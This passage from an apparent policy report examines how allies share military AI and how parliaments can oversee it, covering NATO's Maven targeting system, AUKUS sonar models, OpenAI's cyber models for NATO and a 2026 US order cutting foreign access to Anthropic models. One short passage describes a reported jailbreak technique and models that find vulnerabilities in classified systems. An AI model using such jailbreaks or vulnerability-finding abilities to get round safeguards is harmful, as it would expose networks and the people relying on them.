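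If Belmark had Germany's rules on oversight, its government would have to secure access for its overseers before joining. The overseers can enter their own service's offices but not a Corvian data centre, so they would need the logs of Belmark's questions, the model's test results and a list of the kinds of data used in training. They wouldn't always need to know which country supplied each item, so partners could agree to this access without revealing all their sources.

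The strike itself raises the same questions as the AWACS and Ramstein cases. A Belmark officer who uses the model to guide artillery in a war has much in common with the radar crews over Turkey, so parliament might have to vote even if she works from an office at home. If Belmark only supplied video for training, there may be no deployment to vote on. Corvia's position is closer to Germany's at Ramstein, but its data centre works out which vehicles might be targets rather than just relaying signals, so a sufficient connection is easier to show. Ardal's contribution to the training data would be much harder to assess, because a service that supplies a tenth of the data doesn't necessarily have a tenth of the influence on an answer.

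The dead workers' families would still have to show a serious risk of systematic violations. In principle, a model's logs could help them more than reports of separate strikes, because a model that misclassifies repair trucks as launchers may do so many times. But a mistaken strike isn't automatically a violation of the laws of war. The families would have a better case if commanders kept relying on the model after they knew about its errors, but they could prove that only with records the three governments hold.

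## Military AI that allies already share

NATO's Maven Smart System is closer than any other military AI system that allies share today to the invented one that flagged a repair truck as a launcher. It is a command platform from the American software company Palantir, and it began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

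### How NATO bought Maven

NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO had set out what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes the purchase as one of the fastest in the alliance's history. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025) reports that the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without competition. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, told Rozouvan that nine member countries were already using Maven. At that year's main exercise for testing whether allied systems work together, NATO planned to demonstrate Maven but not to formally test it alongside the others, for "technical reasons".

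NATO didn't disclose the price of Palantir's Maven AI, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). A $480 million Maven contract from 2024 is the US Army's, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

On 22 June 2026 Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. NATO's security accreditation board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so commanders can use it in real missions as well as exercises, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The announcement doesn't mention Palantir. Forsal's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* reports that The Times thought the omission was deliberate, because France and Germany dislike depending on the company.

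More than 10,000 people now use the system. Two US Army officers lead the eight-member team behind it, which plans to double in size, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley, a deputy commander, said during the rollout, according to Janes.

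### From a drone's camera to a strike

Most public detail about Maven comes from the American version, and NATO's may differ. CSIS describes roughly this sequence:

1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents and shows it on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. NATO's team connected 15 systems in its first year.
2. Computer-vision models look for objects such as vehicles in the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
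3. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary language. They can also suggest plans and look for patterns in thousands of detections. NATO's version can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta.

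In exercises in 2023 and 2024, Maven helped a US Army corps with about 20 people on targeting match a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Maven also helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. An oversight committee could never examine so many decisions one by one. Smaller targeting teams also leave far fewer people who might object at the time or testify later.

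NATO has built some of its secrecy rules into Maven. If a country supplies a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting", the software can hide it from anyone choosing targets. Two NATO standards make this possible, one for writing such labels and one for binding them to a file. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) quotes posts in which the system's director said it complies with both.

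This should work better than relying on thousands of officers to remember each country's conditions, and it could give overseers a record of whether the software followed those conditions. But a label on an image doesn't automatically carry over to a model trained on that image, or to an officer's memory of it.

### Submarine sounds under AUKUS

AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, has gone further in sharing the models themselves. Its first pillar covers nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology, including AI.

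In April 2023 the three countries held their first joint AI trial at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles searched for tanks and other military vehicles. The British defence ministry said the teams exchanged AI models between countries and retrained them while the drones were in the air.

That December the three defence ministers announced a more practical use. Their P-8A patrol aircraft hunt submarines by dropping sonobuoys, floating sensors that pick up underwater sound and radio it back. The ministers said common AI algorithms on these aircraft and other systems would process data from each country's sonobuoys. An Australian crew could then use recordings from British buoys without waiting for British analysts.

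The job suits AI because a quiet submarine is hard to pick out from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships, and crews collect more sound than they can listen to. Training the AI takes very sensitive data, because a recording of a Russian submarine shows what a navy can hear and roughly where it was listening.

The ministers didn't give error rates in their statement or say who owns a model trained on all three countries' recordings. Public documents don't make clear how widely crews use the algorithms now. At least in peacetime, a false alarm would usually waste a search rather than kill anyone, so this is probably one of the safer uses of AI for allies to start with.

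### Ukrainian data in British hands

Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 that gives Britain access to scarce data for training military AI. Britain will be the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian platform that holds the data. Thousands of daylight and infrared cameras across the battlefield have recorded millions of objects for the platform, including tanks, infantry and Shahed attack drones. In return, British universities, researchers and companies will help Ukraine, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026).

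Images of this kind are valuable because real targets hide under nets, in smoke and behind trees, and models trained on clear pictures tend to miss them. But the images come from one war, and a model trained on Ukrainian fields might do worse in a Norwegian forest or a city full of civilians. British developers would have to test for that.

The first technology to be trialled uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. A British military site will use it against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence", and the Prime Minister's Office says airports, prisons and railways could use it later. A deal about a foreign war may therefore lead to new surveillance of people in Britain within months, and a member of parliament who supported the deal might want a separate vote on the surveillance.

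Parliament's role depends partly on the agreement's legal form. The government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. These rules don't apply to a memorandum of understanding. The announcement's term, "AI Partnership", could describe either.

### OpenAI's cyber models

NATO is working with OpenAI to protect its own networks. OpenAI said on 17 November that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's figure is a maximum. At that rate, about 116,000 tokens a second, people can check only a small sample. The figure is also a poor measure of results, because a model that rereads the same program many times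 uses tokens each time.

Similar work in the EU provides better evidence. The EU's cyber agency and emergency response team used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). That is a low false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, and NATO has published no comparable result.

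OpenAI also supported the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Participants built and tested AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. The exercise has traditionally trained the attacking side. An agent that finds a flaw in order to fix it has also done much of the work needed to exploit it, so it matters what NATO's contract allows members to do with the models.

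The contract's price isn't public. OpenAI has promised $1 billion to expand subsidised access and other support under the same programme worldwide, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, but it isn't known whether NATO gets a discount. Cheap access could make it harder for NATO to change supplier later, although the NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, says the usage data will help NATO compare competing products. It's unclear which networks the models can access. In March OpenAI was considering work only on unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*.

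### Why a shared model is hard to build

Suppose ten allies want to train one model to recognise missile launchers. They have to get past four obstacles.

The allies meet the first problem when they collect the images. Erik Lin-Greenberg predicted in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that governments would hesitate to share the data AI needs, partly to protect their sources, and would store it in incompatible formats. If one ally releases its pictures to only five of the others, the project can drop those pictures or build two models, one with the pictures and one without. If those are the only pictures taken in snow, dropping them makes the model worse in winter for every ally.

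Software can speed up decisions about releasing data to allies. According to CSIS, the American Maven system has a feature that uses a language model to search the disclosure rules and can automatically send approved material to partners. AI therefore helps decide what allies may see, and a mistake could expose a source or keep a warning from a partner that needs it.

The second obstacle is unequal capability. Lin-Greenberg expected allies to adopt AI at different speeds, and ICDS still found adoption uneven across European NATO countries in November 2026. Poland is paying about $300 million over five years for its own version of Maven, called Saturn, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. Many smaller allies can't afford that. Allies also differ in their data and analysts. In June 2025 NATO's Admiral Vandier asked Britain to supply more intelligence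 as the US shifted its attention towards China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* (2025). An ally that can't run its own tests has to rely on its partner's assurance that the shared model works.

Allies that share military AI also have to agree on how to use it. One country may require an officer to confirm every target, while another lets an officer approve a list. Stanley-Lockman warned about such differences in 2021. According to ICDS, Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the US would comply with NATO's agreed principles, and then American policy changed. The software can have separate settings for each country, but in a joint strike someone has to choose which rules apply.

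The last obstacle is dependence on one supplier, which continues for as long as the system is in use. NATO officers say the alliance owns all its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. A Palantir employee says the alliance owns the software as well. These arrangements should make it hard for Palantir to take the data or switch Maven off remotely. They help less if the company stops fixing faults, unless NATO also has the source code and people who understand it. The contract would settle what "owns" means, but it isn't public.

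A supplier can drop out suddenly, as a dispute in Washington showed. The American version of Maven ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons from their contract. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic went to court. An ally that relied on the same version would have had to change models because of a dispute it had no part in. NATO reduces this risk by supporting several models, but they all run inside one company's platform.

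European alternatives exist, though replacing Maven would take years. France tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in 2026, and Germany's Helsing and France's Thales offer others. If each country buys a different one, some of the connection problems that Maven was meant to solve will return. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) calls the risks of depending on the US "some real and some alarmist", which seems fair. Palantir is unlikely to shut off Maven in a crisis, but the "soft kill switch" is more plausible.

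### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes the main problem for oversight in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The inner box is the AI model, because an engineer can read every number in a neural network and still not know why it labelled one truck a launcher and the next a truck. The outer box is the national security agency that uses the model, because most of its data, rules and mistakes are secret.

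The secrecy around military AI and the difficulty of explaining its answers make each other worse. Outside researchers find many faults in commercial AI by testing it, but they can't test a classified system. Officials can test it, but they may not be able to explain its answers to a committee.

In an alliance, more of how a system works is hidden from its users. A Danish officer with the highest clearance may still not know which country's sensor found a vehicle or what data the model that flagged it was trained on. The company that supplies the model also has trade secrets. Some errors arise only when allies combine their data. Suppose one country labels every truck with a launch rail as a launcher and another labels only loaded ones. Each country's labels are consistent, but a model trained on both sets may learn an inconsistent rule, and nobody who sees only one country's files would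 find the cause.

Deeks's main remedy is for Congress to pass a law on the riskiest national security AI, modelled on the American law on covert action. The covert action law requires the president to approve each covert operation and report it to the intelligence committees. A similar rule for AI would make one person answerable and ensure that at least some members of Congress know a system exists.

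Presidents approve relatively few covert operations, while a targeting system can produce hundreds of recommendations in a day, so the law would have to cover types of use rather than individual recommendations. It would also have to say when an update is big enough to need fresh approval. That could be hard for a system like NATO's Maven. Users and developers built more than 50 applications in it during 2025, and its director expected hundreds of people to be building new ones by the end of 2026. American committees that learn secrets under such a law also can't pass them on to a Dutch or Polish committee.

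Deeks also looks beyond Congress and the courts to others, including technology companies and foreign allies. The Anthropic dispute shows the limits of relying on companies. Within months of Anthropic's refusal, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to supply their technology for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Allies may do better, because they offer things the US can't buy elsewhere, such as radar sites near Russia. A government with strict laws can ask how a system works before connecting its sensors, and the partner has to write down an answer that auditors may read. But a partner can later ignore an ally's conditions, as the US ignored MI5's in 2002. An ally's questions are therefore most useful before it hands over its data, and it has to be willing to refuse.

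### NATO's principles and its review board

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Traceability would matter most to the families in the invented case, because it should let an investigator follow a decision back to the data behind it.

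The principles contain no rule on who outside NATO may check compliance, and no penalties for breaking them. Under them, AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", which a commander could satisfy by explaining a system to other officers. OpenAI says it is "fully committed" to the principles, but no public body can enforce that commitment.

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each member country has a seat. The board's first task was to write a certification standard that would let developers show their systems follow the principles. It advises and sets standards but can't order a commander to stop using a system. Governments choose its members, so it is also open to Gartzke and Naoi's objection about government-appointed overseers. The board is not known to have published a review of Maven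 or the OpenAI models.

The principles also leave gaps between partnerships. Australia and Ukraine aren't in NATO, so neither AUKUS nor the British-Ukrainian agreement comes under the board.

Auditors are more used to publishing what they find. NATO's International Board of Auditors examines the alliance's accounts and the performance of its bodies, and could ask whether a purchase without competition was good value. In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, reported in April 2025 on the Pentagon's wider programme for linking sensors and weapons. Maven is now a core part of that programme. According to CSIS, the GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the programme and hadn't set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. The report gave Congress useful questions to ask without revealing any targets. But a national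 audit office can follow only its own country's money, and it may have no right to see NATO's files.

| System | Who may know | Who may question | Who may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven at NATO | The public knows the purchase date, status and number of users. Price, contract and error rates aren't public. | Parliaments can question their own ministers; NATO's auditors can question its staff. | NATO's governments together. One country can withhold its data. |
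| AUKUS submarine hunting | The public knows of the trials and plans. Error rates and rules on shared models aren't established. | Three parliaments, each with its own ministers and audit office. | Each government, for its own aircraft and data. |
| UK–Ukraine data | The public knows the partners and pilot projects. Ownership of the trained models and limits on their use aren't established. | Each parliament can question its own ministers. | Either government. Ukraine can cut off new data but can't easily remove what models have learned. |
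| OpenAI at NATO | The public knows the company's usage figure. Price, networks and flaws found aren't public. | NATO as the customer, its auditors, and parliaments through ministers. | NATO can stop using the models, OpenAI can withdraw them, and the US government might restrict them. |

Courts could intervene in any of these if someone with the right to sue brought a case, but the people a system harms may never learn that it was involved.

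### What the Dutch parliament managed to find out

Members of the Dutch House of Representatives have been asking about Palantir for more than a year. In July 2025, one member asked which parts of the defence ministry used its software. The state secretary replied that September that he couldn't say, because the ministry had to protect its capabilities (Van Houwelingen and Tuinman, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2025). He attributed the secrecy to this national concern, not to an ally.

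Later that month, Six Dijkstra (2025) complained in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* that Dutch supervisors had no access to the source code of software that processes personal data about large groups of Dutch people. If this is right, the supervisors faced secrecy from the company as well as from the ministry.

In April 2026 the news site Follow the Money reported that the Dutch military police had worked with Palantir and that a minister had kept the contract from parliament. Members asked whether the House had received wrong or incomplete information. The defence ministry began its reply by pointing out that the justice minister had answered the earlier questions, under the division of responsibilities at the time.

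The House then called for a European alternative to Palantir within two years. In June, the Ministerie van Defensie acknowledged that it used Palantir in specific, limited places, partly to work with NATO. According to a letter from the ministry, the government now plans a European system whose basic version should be running by mid-2028, and it would begin to phase out Palantir only then. On 2 July, Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Dassen* that the government end all use of Palantir within two years. The motion specifically mentioned Maven in NATO.

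So the House helped to change the policy before it had a full answer to its first question. Budget power and public attention made up for some of the missing facts, as they did in the Bundestag's votes on aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. But the change applies only to Dutch forces. Maven also runs at NATO's joint command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and the Dutch parliament can't remove it from there.

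## Who got access to frontier models and chips in 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that cut off every ally's access to two of the most capable AI models, both made by the company, at once. Allied parliaments had no minister of their own to hold responsible, whereas the Dutch parliament could at least argue about software that its own ministry had bought.

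### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had launched the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, earlier that week. Both use the same underlying model, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Fable 5 was meant for the public and has filters that pass risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which is better at finding security flaws, was meant for selected organisations.

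The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could apply for licences, but Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreigners access without a licence (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The company couldn't screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

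Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not restrict. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

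To apply these rules, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology, which it had never done. An earlier rule covered model weights, but the Trump administration didn't enforce it. The department also had to treat answering a question over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department didn't already have it.

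The order is a documented case of a supplier's home state cutting off its allies. Everyone noticed at once, so it wasn't covert like the "soft kill switch", and it wasn't aimed at any particular ally.

### Washington's reasons

The government didn't publish the letter and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic and from copies that reporters saw. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Lutnick had apparently named the risk that the regulation requires him to name without giving evidence for it.

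The immediate worry seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic said officials had described only one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

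Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this account because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also conceded that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a method that unlocks a wide range of abilities.

The government had good reason to worry about foreign military use. During a government test, an Anthropic Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). A hostile intelligence service with the same ability could attack allied hospitals and power grids as easily as American ones. If officials had waited for proof that a jailbreak worked, they might have acted too late. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the order's legal reasoning but accepted that the fear of foreign military use had a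 factual basis.

The order's scope is harder to defend. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. A nationality rule is also a poor defence against jailbreaks, because a Russian spy can use an American's account. It also cuts off British network defenders who follow the rules.

No ally is known to have had a say in the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so at least one ally had relevant expertise. The week after he barred citizens of the other G7 countries, Lutnick travelled with President Trump to the group's summit in France.

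### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Semafor reported that more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, could use the model again. The exemption covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. A French engineer at an American power company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, while France's national cybersecurity agency still needed a licence.

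Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, and to report malicious activity to the government. It had also promised to work with the US on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

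The last promise could matter more to allies than the 18 days without access, because it lets one government help plan the release of models that many countries will use. The other governments have no part in those talks.

The department also kept the power to reimpose licence requirements. Lutnick's June 26 letter reserved the right to change them if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that he repeated this when he lifted them. His warning applies to Anthropic's models, but the legal theory behind the order would apply equally to the OpenAI models that NATO began using in November.

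Allies still couldn't use Mythos 5 after the licence rule ended. According to Digi.no's *USA fjerner Anthropics KI-begrensninger* (2026), only a selected group of American companies had access even after 30 June. It's unclear how far this was Anthropic's choice and how far it reflected its understanding with Washington.

Other developers faced similar pressure without a formal order. On 26 June another AI company released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were. OpenAI, whose model had also gone through government reviews, called such reviews unsustainable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

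### Glasswing and the Ankara summit

Allies were already competing for access before the order. Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public because the model could find severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

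This is a sensible way to release a dangerous tool, but someone has to choose which defenders get access. According to Stanciuc, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first. EU institutions publicly demanded access. Anthropic was still discussing access with a handful of organisations in India when the June order arrived. The US sometimes gave more allies access through Glasswing and sometimes imposed export controls, so allies couldn't plan around either policy.

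On 22 June, while the order was in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning about AI. Citizens of the four members other than the United States still needed an American licence to use Anthropic's newest models, so belonging to even the closest intelligence alliance didn't guarantee access to a commercial model.

The order had ended by the time NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but the argument about access continued. Stanciuc, drawing on reporting by Politico, wrote that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the US decided which allies could use the most advanced AI. European governments were frustrated. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can use any capability their adversaries have, provided they move first. But Stanciuc expected the subject to barely come up at the official summit, so the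 governments' main arguments would happen in private, where parliaments couldn't follow them.

### Pax Silica, from December to November

Jacob Helberg of the US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure behind AI. Singapore, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the US signed a declaration that AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* called non-binding. The broadcaster VOA (2026) omits Britain from its list of founders.

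Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the Pax Silica consortium in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of 25 June, counting the EU as one. Thirty-five countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity that day, while the order against foreign users of Anthropic's models was still in force.

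Helberg has described the purpose in competitive terms. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he said the US must win the races for innovation, market share and secure supply chains, and must make American-led systems "the global default". He accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". The State Department says Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China. After the San Francisco signing in November, China's foreign ministry repeated its objection to closed, exclusive groups.

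The June list includes Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy, whereas the "entente" that Amodei proposed was a league of democracies. The three have energy, money or minerals, so including them makes sense for a supply chain, but it weakens any hope that accountability to voters will lead a coalition's members to restrain each other.

Ten of the 21 members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, they agree to safeguard sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. It covers technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications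 networks, and the digital platforms that manage them.

These definitions are broad enough to cover a chip design, a container terminal and probably the weights of a frontier model. Governments could use them to justify strict secrecy or investment rules at home. But the text doesn't appear to be legally binding. The signatories mostly "recognize", "affirm" and "resolve", and there is no deadline, penalty, dispute procedure or ratification process. Each country will enforce its own policies and cooperate with the others.

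The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but don't promise each other chips or models. They don't mention parliaments, courts or individual rights.

The real work would happen in five proposed working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains
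- the security and resilience of AI

These topics come from the State Department's summary. The declaration only says that there will be groups. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The group on AI security looks the most important for oversight, because it could decide who tests models and who learns the results. The participants haven't published rules on membership, minutes or reports for any of the groups.

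US officials had expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign too, but there's no public sign that they did.

### The chip rule a day later

On 16 November, the day after the signing, the Commerce Department released new export rules for advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They took effect on 19 November.

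Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule's main aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they can't buy directly.

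This is a real loophole, and closing it fits the declaration's promise to protect sensitive technology. The rule also has a firmer legal basis than the June order. It puts the condition on the chips when they are shipped, so the department doesn't have to claim that renting out a computer is an export.

But the rule also restricts three of the countries that had just signed. Singapore and the UAE now need licences for advanced chips, as do Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres in the UAE don't need a licence if only preapproved companies are involved. Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized", so companies that make or package chips for them need a licence unless the designer already has a separate approval. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers without that approval.

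Recipients in Singapore with headquarters in the US are exempt from the licence rule but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. Washington has a reasonable ground for the exemption, since it can supervise American companies more easily, but the exemption also pushes allies towards American-owned data centres.

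The timing was especially awkward for Israel because Erez Askal, the head of its National AI Directorate, had welcomed the declaration as an example of "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology together and rely less on outside suppliers (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). The declaration gave Israel no right to be warned about the rule or to object before it took effect.

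The department also formally repealed the old rule on model weights, which it hadn't been enforcing. The repeal leaves companies and allies with less published law to consult on models, even though Lutnick had shown in June that he could restrict a model by private letter.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump gave responsibility for AI to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton already reports to the president in his intelligence post.

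As far as is publicly known, Trump created the force by announcement, not by an act of Congress. If so, it has only the powers that the president and existing laws give its members. Congress can still refuse to fund its work, and the intelligence committees can question Clayton about his other job. But choosing an intelligence chief could move more AI decisions into closed hearings. It also gives allied intelligence services an obvious contact, which allied parliaments don't have.

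### Join, ask for access or build

Allies have tried three responses to American control, often at the same time. The first is to join American-led groups. The November rule shows that membership doesn't protect a country from new restrictions, although members may get earlier warning or easier licences once the working groups start. Nine governments apparently thought these possible benefits were reason enough to sign, especially since signing created no legal commitments.

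Others want guaranteed access. A contract with an AI company isn't enough, because Anthropic had to obey Lutnick whatever it had promised its customers. An ally would need a promise from the US government, such as 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency. Washington would probably insist on deciding what counts as an emergency.

An ally could ask for a copy of the weights instead. But Lutnick's order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so the ally might have needed permission to pass its copy from one agency to another.

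Building alternatives gives allies more control, but it takes longer. France has its Arcadia command system, and the Dutch government wants a European replacement for Palantir by mid-2028. RUSI has only proposed the joint British-Canadian fund for military AI, and the partnership without the US or China outlined in the Oxford blueprint has no members yet. Most of these efforts would still rely on American chips, at least at first. Under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new American authorisation if the centre starts serving restricted companies. A European data centre running a European model could therefore still depend on decisions in Washington.

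### Looking for a vote, a hearing or a judge

No legislature had to vote on any of these measures before they took effect. The president and his ministers could act under powers Congress had already given them, and the ten governments chose a form of declaration that needs no ratification. Moravcsik predicted that governments would prefer such forms. But commercial export licensing has always left many decisions to officials, so allied parliaments didn't lose a vote they used to have.

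| Measure | Who may know | Who may question | Who may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The public knows its main terms from Anthropic, lawyers and leaks. The government didn't publish it. | Congress and US courts. Allied parliaments can ask only their own ministers. | The Commerce Department, Congress by law, or possibly a US court |
| Glasswing | The public knows that the programme exists and roughly who got access. | Anthropic's customers, Congress, and each parliament through its own ministers | Anthropic or the US government. An ally can only stop using the models. |
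| San Francisco Declaration | Anyone can read the text. The working groups have published no rules. | Each country's parliament, if it has an effective one | Any signatory can stop taking part. |
| November chip rule | Anyone can read the rule. Licence decisions are usually confidential. | Anyone can send comments. Congress can question officials. | The Commerce Department, Congress by law, or possibly a US court |
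| Super Intelligence Force | The public knows who leads it. | Congress | The president, or Congress through its budget |

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in an American court to overturn the June order, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Its case was harder than an ordinary challenge to an agency because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review. Once Lutnick lifted the restrictions, a judge could also decide that there was nothing left to overturn, which would leave the department's legal theory untested.

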